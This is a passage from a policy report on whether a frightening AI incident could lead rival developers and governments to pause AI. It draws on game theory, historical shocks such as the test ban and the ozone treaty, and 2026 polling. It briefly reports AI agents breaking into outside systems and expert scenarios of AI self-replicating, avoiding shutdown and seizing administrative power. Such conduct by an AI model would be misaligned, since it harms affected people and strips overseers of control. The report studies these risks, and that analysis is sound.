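Some evidence suggests that publicity has this effect outside the models. Morris and Shin cite Chwe (1998), who found that advertisers paid more per viewer for the Super Bowl's huge audience when they sold products that people prefer if others buy them too, such as beer or Macintosh computers. But *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (2015) quotes a laboratory experiment that found "only small differences in behavior" between sessions with common information and sessions with private information. The figures in the table are therefore best read as what fully rational players would do, and real executives may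 respond less.

A very clear public event may also leave both racing and pausing possible. Morris and Shin find that both outcomes can become possible again if public evidence is precise enough compared with private evidence, as they were when everyone knew θ exactly. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) disputes that more precise public evidence always has this effect, and finds that only one outcome remains if players openly disagree enough about the payoffs. AI developers do openly disagree about the danger.

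Where both outcomes are possible, players need a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that each expects the others to choose it. One developer could provide it by visibly stopping. *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (2022) studies a leader that moves first on imperfect evidence while the others watch. The others can learn from its move about both the situation and the leader's intentions. They would presumably learn more from a stop that required a large sacrifice than from a speech.

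Timing has to be common knowledge too. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) analyses games in which two armies win only if both attack early enough, and an attack by one alone harms both. Similarly, developers who all see the same frightening event and know that the others saw it still need to know what everyone will stop doing and by when. The event doesn't give them that information, so somebody must have announced it already or be able to announce it before the alarm fades.

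## What past shocks did to dangerous technologies

Political scientists have studied for decades what governments manage to do before alarm fades. In a 1984 book based on interviews with American health and transport policymakers, John Kingdon described three streams that mostly run separately: problems, policies that specialists have already worked out, and politics, meaning the public mood and who holds office. When all three meet, a "policy window" opens for a short time, and a law that opponents have always blocked can pass. A disaster may open the window, but it supplies only the problem, so the policy and the political support have to come from elsewhere.

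Thomas Birkland made Kingdon's loose notion of a "focusing event" measurable. He defines it as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public almost simultaneously. (This last feature is close to the common knowledge that matters so much in global games.) Birkland calls these events only "potential" focusing events because nobody can predict how much attention one will get. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) applies his definition to COVID.

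Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why policy stays the same for years and then changes suddenly, a pattern called punctuated equilibrium. Leaders can attend to only a few issues, so they leave the rest to officials who follow routine. Policy changes suddenly when something forces leaders to deal with one of those issues again. But the equilibrium is a settled arrangement inside one government, while a coordinated pause needs an arrangement between rivals.

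### How often events lead to law

Events change what politicians talk about much more reliably than they change the law. Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed the dominant issues on the agenda. But according to DeLeo and colleagues, later research suggests that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem builds up, not after a one-off event. Birkland (2019) argues in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but that it isn't guaranteed to change anything and doesn't create new politics by itself.

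The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is the standard example of a shock that led to regulation. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years, but in 1990 it passed a law that substantially changed how the industry had to prevent and clean them up, while still allowing companies to ship oil.

*Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change* (Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti, 2026) reviewed 86 studies and found that 85% reported changes in what governments did. That figure can't be used to estimate how likely the next crisis is to change policy, because the review included only studies that examined the link between a crisis and change, and few researchers write about a crisis after which nothing happened.

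A fairer test is to start with a set of countries and look at what happened in each. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, did this for 85 countries that had scored their own progress on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk. About three-quarters reported improvement between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. However, countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters improved no more than the others, and if anything slightly less. Chile and Japan both had disasters much worse than their long-term averages, but Chile then reported a large improvement and Japan almost none.

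The scores are self-reported, and governments may overrate themselves. But this would hide the effect of disasters only if the hardest-hit governments overrated themselves less than others did. Galanis (2026) describes similar findings for climate policy, where disasters often have little or no effect on laws to cut emissions. Galanis suggests this is because rebuilding takes up money and attention just when prevention looks most urgent.

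*Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025) introduces 14 newer studies that reach similar conclusions. Crises raise hopes of transformation but often produce fragmented or merely symbolic responses, and whether change lasts depends on institutions, leaders and political incentives. One of the studies finds that if leaders don't explain what a crisis meant, the opportunity for change passes and officials return to their old routines.

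These are averages, mostly across hazards that nobody was racing to build. The cases below are closer to AI. For each, it helps to know what restraint followed and how soon, whether a proposal already existed, what the parties lost by stopping, whether they could check on each other, and how long the restraint lasted.

### The Cuban missile crisis and the test ban

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the superpowers were close to nuclear war. Just over nine months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

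The push for a test ban began years before the Cuban missile crisis, so the treaty is not a clear case of a shock ending a race. Public alarm about testing spread in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout. Within weeks, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to tests. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the Americans and British proposed a draft treaty banning all except underground tests, but the Soviet government rejected it.

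The three powers had already tried a pause. From November 1958 they stopped testing while they negotiated, with no treaty and no inspectors. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The next month it set off the largest bomb ever exploded. Of all the nuclear agreements, this moratorium most resembles what many people now want from AI developers.

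The missile crisis seems to have made President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, keener to reach an agreement. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Americans wanted at least seven. The two sides got around this by leaving out underground tests, the only kind they couldn't reliably detect from abroad. In June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks.

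The superpowers gave up little under the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, because they could move their tests underground. Both carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The Soviet leadership had also concluded from the Cuban Missile Crisis that it needed more missiles, and its stockpile grew from roughly 3,300 warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in 1986. France and China never signed the treaty, and China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

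The treaty reduced fallout as intended, and its three original parties have complied with it for more than sixty years. But it is a weak precedent for a pause in AI, because the arms race continued and the shock may well have sped it up.

### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978. In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but not to cutting CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning by more than a third each spring.

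The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, 28 months after the discovery. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required a complete phase-out by 1996. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

It is less clear how much the ozone hole contributed to the Montreal Protocol. Negotiations were already under way, and scientists hadn't yet established that CFCs were causing the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later said that the hole had not driven the talks. But the public had heard of it, and it probably helped to tighten the protocol once measurements showed that CFCs were the cause.

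The economics of cutting CFCs were unusually favorable. CFCs made up only about 2% of sales at DuPont, the largest producer, and the company could also expect to sell the substitutes. American officials calculated that cutting CFCs would be worthwhile for the United States even if no other country cut them. The United States was therefore like a player in the two-developer game who prefers to pause even when its rival races, which makes trust much less important.

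The protocol also made joining more attractive as more countries joined, because members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed outside. Poorer countries received money to help them switch. Scientists can also detect cheating by sampling the atmosphere, a method that would not reveal a secret AI training run. In 2018, they noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and within a year they had traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

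### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The federal regulator stopped granting operating licences for about a year and tightened its rules. By the end of the year, the power companies had set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, knowing that another accident anywhere could end the industry. But most of the companies were regional monopolies, so a cautious company didn't lose customers to a reckless one, as a cautious AI developer might.

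The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island reinforced a retreat from nuclear power that had already begun in the United States, though many people believe the accident killed the industry. Baumgartner and Jones, whom Birkland quotes, judged that the civilian nuclear option was "for all practical purposes, dead" by 1974. The public had stopped seeing reactors as a source of cheap, safe energy, and Congress had broken up the agency that promoted them. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974.

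No one had died in the accident and there was no visible damage, so the industry's witnesses also presented it to Congress as good news, saying that the backup systems had worked. Oil companies could not do the same after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which produced pictures of oil-covered birds, and they testified less often than they had before it.

Even this retreat held back only future plants. Companies finished many of the reactors they were already building, and American nuclear capacity roughly doubled during the 1980s.

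The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 was far worse, and the Soviet government admitted it only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted two treaties, one on giving early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other after them. The International Atomic Energy Agency had drawn up guidelines on both subjects before the disaster. Both treaties are still in force, but neither requires countries to close reactors.

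Countries made their own decisions about closing reactors, and these often didn't last. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy shut its last plants in 1990. After Three Mile Island, Sweden held a referendum, and its parliament then promised to end nuclear power by 2010. After Chernobyl, parliament decided that closures would start in the mid-1990s, but it dropped that timetable in 1991 and in 2010 allowed companies to replace old reactors with new ones. Engineers restarted Chernobyl's undamaged reactors and ran the last one until December 2000.

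A country that depends on a technology evidently finds it hard to switch off, even at the site of the disaster.

### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

The nuclear freeze campaign is the best test of what public alarm can do without an accident. In 1980, the arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to verify that the other had stopped. Her proposal was almost exactly the kind of coordinated pause this report considers.

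The proposed nuclear freeze had wide public support. In June 1982, as many as a million people marched in New York, and in November voters backed a freeze in eight of the nine states that held a referendum on it. The House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution in May 1983, but three weeks later it voted to release money for a new nuclear missile, the MX. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn.

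In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. President Reagan, who had seen it in advance, wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. He concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and that there must never be a nuclear war. American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks.

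Reagan opposed a nuclear freeze because he thought it would lock in a Soviet advantage. Anyone who believes they are behind has the same objection to any pause, and fear doesn't resolve it.

Four years later, the two countries agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They eliminated nearly 2,700 and let each other's inspectors watch their sites. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. Reagan had proposed the basic bargain in 1981, before the film and the largest marches.

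Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. It plausibly made Reagan more willing to negotiate, and his public language had softened by January 1984. But the agreement came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power and accepted intrusive inspections. Before then, the same alarm in the West had led to resolutions and a missile build-up. The treaty covered only a small part of the arsenals, and both sides kept many other weapons that could reach the same targets.

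### COVID and gain-of-function research

COVID was much deadlier than any of these events, but it was a poor focusing event by Birkland's definition. DeLeo and colleagues point out that it built up over weeks, struck everywhere at once, and was known to health officials before the public. It still dominated politics, and Congress passed eleven laws in response between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. These laws paid for tests, treatment and economic support, but none tried to prevent a similar crisis. DeLeo and colleagues wrote during the pandemic, but prevention did not do much better afterwards. President Biden's main spending plan lost about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness before a much smaller version of the plan became law.

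Gain-of-function research has been paused at least twice. In January 2012, after two teams had made bird flu spread between ferrets, 39 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year. In 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. No one fell ill, yet within months the government stopped funding about twenty projects on influenza and two coronaviruses. It lifted that pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review.

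Two small scares each led to a pause within months, but after a pandemic that killed millions, there was no comparable halt for five years. In 2012 the few researchers involved could agree among themselves to stop, and in 2014 a single funder could stop the work by withholding money. After COVID the issue became politicised, so supporting restrictions could look like taking a political side.

The Biden administration eventually issued stricter rules for reviewing such research in 2024, due to take effect in May 2025. The day before they did, President Trump signed an order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended other federally funded work of this kind until his officials had written a new policy. That summer, the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects. Officials missed the order's 120-day deadline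 for finishing the policy.

The same order gave them 90 days to replace the rules on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. They had still not published the replacement by February 2026, when the Senate was considering a bill to make screening compulsory.

These events complicate Soares's inference from COVID. The claim that governments did nothing is too strong for the United States, where a change of president made action possible when the pandemic had not. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the policies were already there, but the politics weren't favourable until then. *Will there be warning shots?* concedes in a note that Washington seemed inclined to stop paying for the research, but finds little or no coordination between countries, which is what matters most for a pause in AI. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization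 adopted an agreement on pandemics that doesn't ban gain-of-function research, and the United States, which was leaving the organisation, took no part.

### Shocks that led somewhere else

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act in just over six weeks. According to Birkland, the political right had wanted many if not most of its provisions for years. The official commission on the attacks started work more than a year later, after Congress had passed its main laws in response, so officials chose most of the remedies before anyone had finished working out what had gone wrong.

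The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was even less connected to the September 11 attacks. Its aim also predated them, since a 1998 law had made it American policy to support removing Saddam Hussein's government. The 9/11 Commission later found no evidence that Iraq had worked with al-Qaeda on the attacks. After a shock, a ready proposal has an advantage whether or not it is a good one.

The attacks produced some relevant and lasting restraint. Airlines strengthened cockpit doors, and governments changed aviation security around the world. But a response can leave a country more exposed to other dangers. Birkland (2009) notes that disasters create pressure to "do something", and asks whether policymakers learn the right lessons. His Scholars Strategy Network profile, *Thomas A. Birkland*, summarises a study finding that the shift to homeland security had weakened the government's ability to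 manage natural disasters, as became clear during Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

The response to a shock can be narrow, as it was after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001. American spending on biodefence rose from about $700 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002, but much of the money went to fighting anthrax. Congressional investigators later found that one anthrax vaccine had taken up nearly half of the national emergency stockpile's budget over a decade.

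Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, did the most to speed up a race. When the Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, amateurs around the world could pick up its signal by radio, so nearly everyone learned of it at once. Within a year, the United States had created NASA and the research agency now called DARPA, and passed a law to fund science education. President Eisenhower was not very worried, because secret flights over Soviet territory had given him a better idea of Soviet capabilities, but he couldn't publish that evidence.

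Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the gap favoured the Americans. The United States still deployed about a thousand long-range missiles by 1967.

Sputnik was sudden, public and frightening, and people had no doubt about what had happened. Americans concluded that their rival was ahead, and nothing about rockets suggested that building more of them would endanger the builder. In January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called the release of a powerful Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, "AI's Sputnik moment". After an alarming AI incident in China, Washington could conclude either that China is ahead or that building such systems endangers the builder.

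### The cases compared

The delay in the table runs from the shock to the first relevant rule or agreement.

| Shock | What followed | Delay | Proposal ready? | Cost of stopping | Could others check? | How long it held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Ban on tests except underground | 9 months | Yes | Low | Yes, from abroad | Over 60 years |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Cuts in CFCs, then a phase-out | 28 months | Partly | Low to moderate | Yes, from air samples | Nearly 40 years |
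| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Licensing halt and stricter rules | Months | Partly | Low for new plants, as demand had collapsed | Yes, within one country | Halt: about a year. Stricter rules: decades |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Treaties on warning and help, some national phase-outs | 5 months | Yes, for the treaties | Treaties: low. Phase-outs: high | Partly | Treaties: 40 years. Sweden's phase-out: abandoned |
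| Freeze movement and *The Day After*, 1980–83 | No freeze, later a treaty on one class of missile | 4 years after the film | Yes | Freeze: high. Treaty: moderate | Yes, once Moscow accepted inspectors | Treaty: about 31 years |
| COVID, 2020 | American limits on funding, no global ban | Over 4 years | Yes | Low | With difficulty | Too early to tell |
| 11 September 2001 | New security laws and the invasion of Iraq | 6 weeks for the first major law | Yes | No technology to stop | Not relevant | Many security rules remain |
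| Sputnik, 1957 | Faster race in space and missiles | Months | Yes, for building more | Not tried | Poorly at first | No restraint |

The test ban came nine months after the missile crisis but nine years after Nehru's appeal, and the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the chemists' warning. Anyone who expects a shock to produce a treaty within a year overlooks the earlier years of work. By the autumn of 2026, governments had spent only a few years discussing limits on frontier AI, and they had no draft treaty comparable to the one of August 1962.

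A ready proposal is not enough, however. The freeze campaign had one, along with millions of supporters, but it lacked a way for countries to stop without giving up much. The two agreements between rivals that lasted longest, on nuclear testing and on CFCs, both allowed for a substitute. Physicists could test underground, and manufacturers could use other chemicals to cool refrigerators.

### Whether only unwanted things are easy to ban

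People who discuss AI governance sometimes conclude from this history that a technology is easy to ban as long as nobody really wants it. Their usual examples are chemical weapons (which are not very effective against a modern army), CFCs (which had good substitutes) and human cloning. If they are right, the prospects for an AI pause are poor, because almost everyone with money or an army wants AI.

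People wanted cold food and working air conditioners, and they gave up CFCs because they could keep both without them. Whether people want a technology therefore matters less than whether they can get most of what it gives them in another way. For AI, existing models might provide that alternative. A company that could keep selling its present models would lose much less from a pause in training than one that had to switch them off, although it would still give up whatever it expected to earn from the next generation.

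Low demand for a technology makes a ban possible but doesn't guarantee one. Gain-of-function research is a small field, yet it still faces no global ban. Someone has to want a ban enough to push it through, and small groups of specialists can defend their work well when other people aren't paying attention.

The slow spread of nuclear weapons is the main counterexample. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Shocks contributed to this slow spread. After India's test in 1974, countries that exported nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control its sale. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency gained wider inspection powers.

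This shows that governments can restrain a very desirable technology, but two unusual conditions helped, in addition to the superpowers' pressure on their allies. A country that wants a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and fairly hard to hide. And in return for giving up the bomb, countries received help with civilian nuclear power and, in many cases, an ally's protection.

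Advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, are AI's partial equivalent of enriched uranium. But better software lets developers do more with the same chips, so any limit on chips would have to tighten over time. Unlike a nuclear arsenal, which earns its owner no money, AI models earn more as they become more capable. And while everyone knows roughly what a nuclear bomb will do, nobody knows at what point AI models would become uncontrollable.

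### How far the cases can be trusted

Eight cases are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If only the test ban and the Montreal Protocol count as lasting, joint restraint by the parties that mattered most, two of the eight succeeded. If the eight were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 3% and 65%.

These cases are not a random sample either, because people remember shocks that changed something. Suppose 100 frightening events produce ten lasting agreements, and historians write about nine of those ten events but only 18 of the other 90. A reader would find nine successes in 27 famous cases, or 33%, when the true rate was 10%. The bias can run the other way when someone picks a notorious failure such as COVID to make a point. Nohrstedt and colleagues avoided this problem by including countries regardless of what happened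 to them, and they found no link between the size of a disaster and later policy change.

It is also hard to say what would have happened without these shocks. The test ban might have come in 1964 anyway, and American utilities would probably have stopped ordering reactors without Three Mile Island.

The largest difference between these cases and AI is commercial. DuPont could give up a product that made up about 2% of its sales, but frontier models are nearly the whole business of Anthropic and OpenAI. No government in these cases had to restrain a technology that so many investors expected to become the most valuable in the world.

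## Surveys, forecasts and experiments on whether alarm changes minds

A government may take on powerful investors if enough voters insist, but polls are an imperfect guide to whether voters would insist over AI. Public alarm means widespread, felt fear, whereas most poll questions measure only whether people agree, when asked, that AI is risky. Someone who tells a pollster that AI might end humanity may still vote based on other issues, such as the price of petrol.

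### Whether worry rose after the July break-in

Americans were turning against AI well before OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in July 2026. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported a Quinnipiac poll from that March in which 55% of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of 3,488 adults who answered in late June, just before the break-in, were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years, which included the release of ChatGPT. The far more capable models that followed seem to have added little to their concern.

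Most surveys capture a single moment, as Our World in Data's *Data update* points out, so repeated questions are especially useful. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI could end the human race. In later polls about the same concern, the share who were very or somewhat concerned fell and then rose again.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
| --- | --- |
| April 2023 | 46% |
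| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

YouGov (2023) polled 1,989 people in November 2023, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey of 1,110. The seven-point fall between them is larger than sampling error would normally produce. YouGov then recorded a six-point rise in the three months to June 2025. Neither change followed an AI disaster, so a shift of six or seven points after July 2026 would not by itself show that the break-in had changed opinion.

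Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If the break-in had frightened people regardless of their politics, concern should have risen in both groups. A plausible explanation is that people took their cue from politicians they trust. President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* notes. The same article reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 40% of Democrats but only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI.

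The partisan split is wider on some questions than on others. In a September poll for Politico, 17% of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). So the most frightened people may be spread fairly evenly between the parties, while milder worry differs by party.

The September polls also can't isolate the effect of the break-in. Several pollsters interviewed people within days of Amodei and other executives calling for a slower pace, so respondents may have been reacting to those calls instead.

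Comparing different polls is even riskier. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. This difference does not necessarily mean that fear doubled over the summer, because "moderate risk" is a much easier answer to give than "likely". In the October poll, 33% chose "high risk".

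In an August 2025 Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults, 47% said AI was bad for humanity and less than a third said it wasn't, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI*. In an October 2026 Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society. The ten-point difference may not mean that opinion became more negative, because about a fifth or more of the 2025 respondents hadn't taken a side, while nearly everyone did in 2026. Among those who took a side in 2025, nearly 60% were already negative.

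Fear about jobs has risen more clearly. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Those workers might well support retraining or limits on where employers use AI, but their worry has little to do with AI agents escaping from a laboratory.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in exit polls from November's midterms that most voters thought AI did more harm than good. But a majority of adults had already expected this in March. The exit polls therefore show that a negative view of AI lasted, but not that the summer's events strengthened it or that September's fears of extinction lasted too.

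### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Americans also favoured slower AI development years before the break-in. In July 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. The shocks of 2026 clearly didn't create this majority. The lower figure in 2026 may not mean that support fell, because the two polls asked different questions.

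Support shrinks as the proposed measure gets stricter. For the Politico poll, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 Americans between 13 and 15 September whether they would rather pause AI development to reduce the risks or continue it. Pausing won by 48% to 31%, and the rest didn't know. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 adults over the next few days and found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. People preferred to slow it down, yet most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

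Both wishes are hard to satisfy together unless China slows down too. Many voters are therefore much like the developers, who say they would hold back if their rivals did.

Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that in each of the six countries, 45% to 51% favoured a pause and 31% to 40% favoured continuing. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* adds that most people in several countries would accept falling behind if it meant a safer approach.

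People find it easier to accept second place when their country has little chance of coming first. Nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States must keep its lead even if that meant taking risks. The poll also didn't cover China, whose government would have to agree to a lasting pause.

### How much voters care

The early June survey that Jain presented is the best evidence on whether people who believe in a danger act on it. Only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction, most of them (25% of all voters) left it off their list. The remaining 2% or so make up about one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among all other voters, about one in 18 listed AI. Both fractions are approximate because the percentages are rounded. Voters who expected extinction were thus hardly more likely than others to treat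 AI as a leading political issue.

Some of them may not have meant their answer very seriously. Others may have believed it but seen no way to act on it by voting. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and a voter who trusts neither has little reason to choose between them on that issue.

Jain's survey came before the break-in, but AI doesn't seem to have become a leading issue by the election. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten who named any other issue. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in October. According to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm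 elections*, half of the 1,057 registered voters in that survey called the economy extremely important to their vote, and climate change came last of the 11 topics at 29%.

Data centres were the part of AI that did matter in the election. CBS News found that they were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue, and that large majorities opposed having one in their own community. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, was among the candidates who made data centres central to their campaigns. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 65% of adults already opposed having one nearby, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise.

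This opposition might slow AI development somewhat, because developers need the computing power. But a company that can't build in one town can look for another, and American voters have no influence over construction in China. Voters who want lower electricity bills might also be satisfied if the company paid for its own power station.

Politicians have to consider how strongly people feel as well as how many agree. Suppose voters split as in the Politico poll, with 48% favouring a pause and 31% wanting development to continue. If 2% of the first group and 5% of the second would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who endorsed a pause would gain about 1% of voters and lose about 1.6%. These switching rates are invented, and supporters of a pause could just as well be the ones who feel more strongly. But the companies' allies have more money. Birnbaum reported that Andreessen and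 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation.

The nuclear freeze campaign didn't get a freeze, even though it had far more committed supporters than the call for an AI pause had in 2026.

### What would change experts' minds

A few studies have asked experts what would make them more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The "concerned" group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of whom had excellent records at forecasting other subjects, put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their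 minds the most.

Discussion barely moved either group. The project's most useful question was whether an independent evaluator would discover an AI that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics expected such a discovery to raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.0%. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), the version published in *Risk Analysis*, presents the project as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree do research together.

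A tenfold increase may not be enough to change what a sceptic does, depending on how much the sceptic thinks there is to lose. In the earlier game between two developers, a developer would pause only if the expected loss L was above 2 and it was confident enough that its rival would pause too. If the sceptic puts the loss from a disaster at 100, the discovery raises L from 0.1 to 1, and the sceptic will keep racing even if certain that the rival will pause. If the sceptic puts the loss at 1,000, L rises from 1 to 10, and 20% confidence in the rival is enough for the sceptic to pause.

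Participants also considered escalating disasters in which AI killed many people or caused major damage. The concerned group thought existential risk would be lower after such disasters, apparently because they expected society to respond. This judgment, from people who already took the danger seriously, supports the hopeful view of warning shots.

In a separate study, the same institute asked experts about AI taking administrative power away from people, whether or not it caused deaths or damage. The answers were less hopeful. The experts didn't expect such an event to reduce the risk, possibly because they thought people wouldn't react strongly enough or would find it hard to regain the power they had lost. Only four to six experts answered each question, and the researchers warned against reading too much into any single number.

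People are not always right about what will change their minds. These forecasts are also old, and AI has since surprised forecasters. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the most accurate generalist forecasters gave AI on average only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. But a sceptic who was wrong about how fast AI would improve can still think that people will be able to control it.

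The institute's conditional questions are more useful here than a plain forecast of a pause or treaty, because a plain forecast combines the chance of a shock with the chance that a shock would lead to an agreement. Someone might put the chance that a shock happens and leads to a pause at 6% because they think a major incident is 60% likely but would have only a 10% chance of causing one. Another person might also say 6% because they think an incident is only 10% likely but would have a 60% chance of causing a pause. The second person agrees with the hopeful view about what shocks can do, and the first mostly disagrees.

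### Experiments on news and committed minorities

Unlike polls and forecasts, experiments can show cause and effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

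So advocates who warn about extinction probably don't lose people who care mostly about bias or misinformation. But the experiments measured opinions shortly after people read the headlines, so they don't show whether the worry would have lasted or changed anyone's vote.

Campaigners sometimes hope they don't need to persuade most people, because a committed minority can bring the others along. The usual evidence is an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues (2018), *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each suggested a name for it. Pairs earned money when their suggestions matched. No one could see what the whole group was doing, but each group soon settled on a single name.

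The researchers then added people who were told to always use the same new name. When these people made up less than about a quarter of the group, the old name survived. At about a quarter or more, most of the others switched to the new one. A difference of only a few people could therefore determine whether a group switched.

The experiment is good evidence that a convention can look stable until shortly before it collapses. But players had no reason to care which name the group settled on, so the choice was like deciding which side of the road to drive on. AI developers care a great deal about whether they race or pause. Once almost everyone has adopted a new name, the last person using the old one earns nothing, whereas the last developer still racing could take the lead.

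Developers also can't deal with their rivals one at a time. A player in the naming game does well by matching most partners, but one company can make a pause fail. If an American developer thinks each of its four main domestic rivals is 80% likely to pause, and their choices are independent, the chance that all four will pause is 0.8^4, or about 41%, without counting China.

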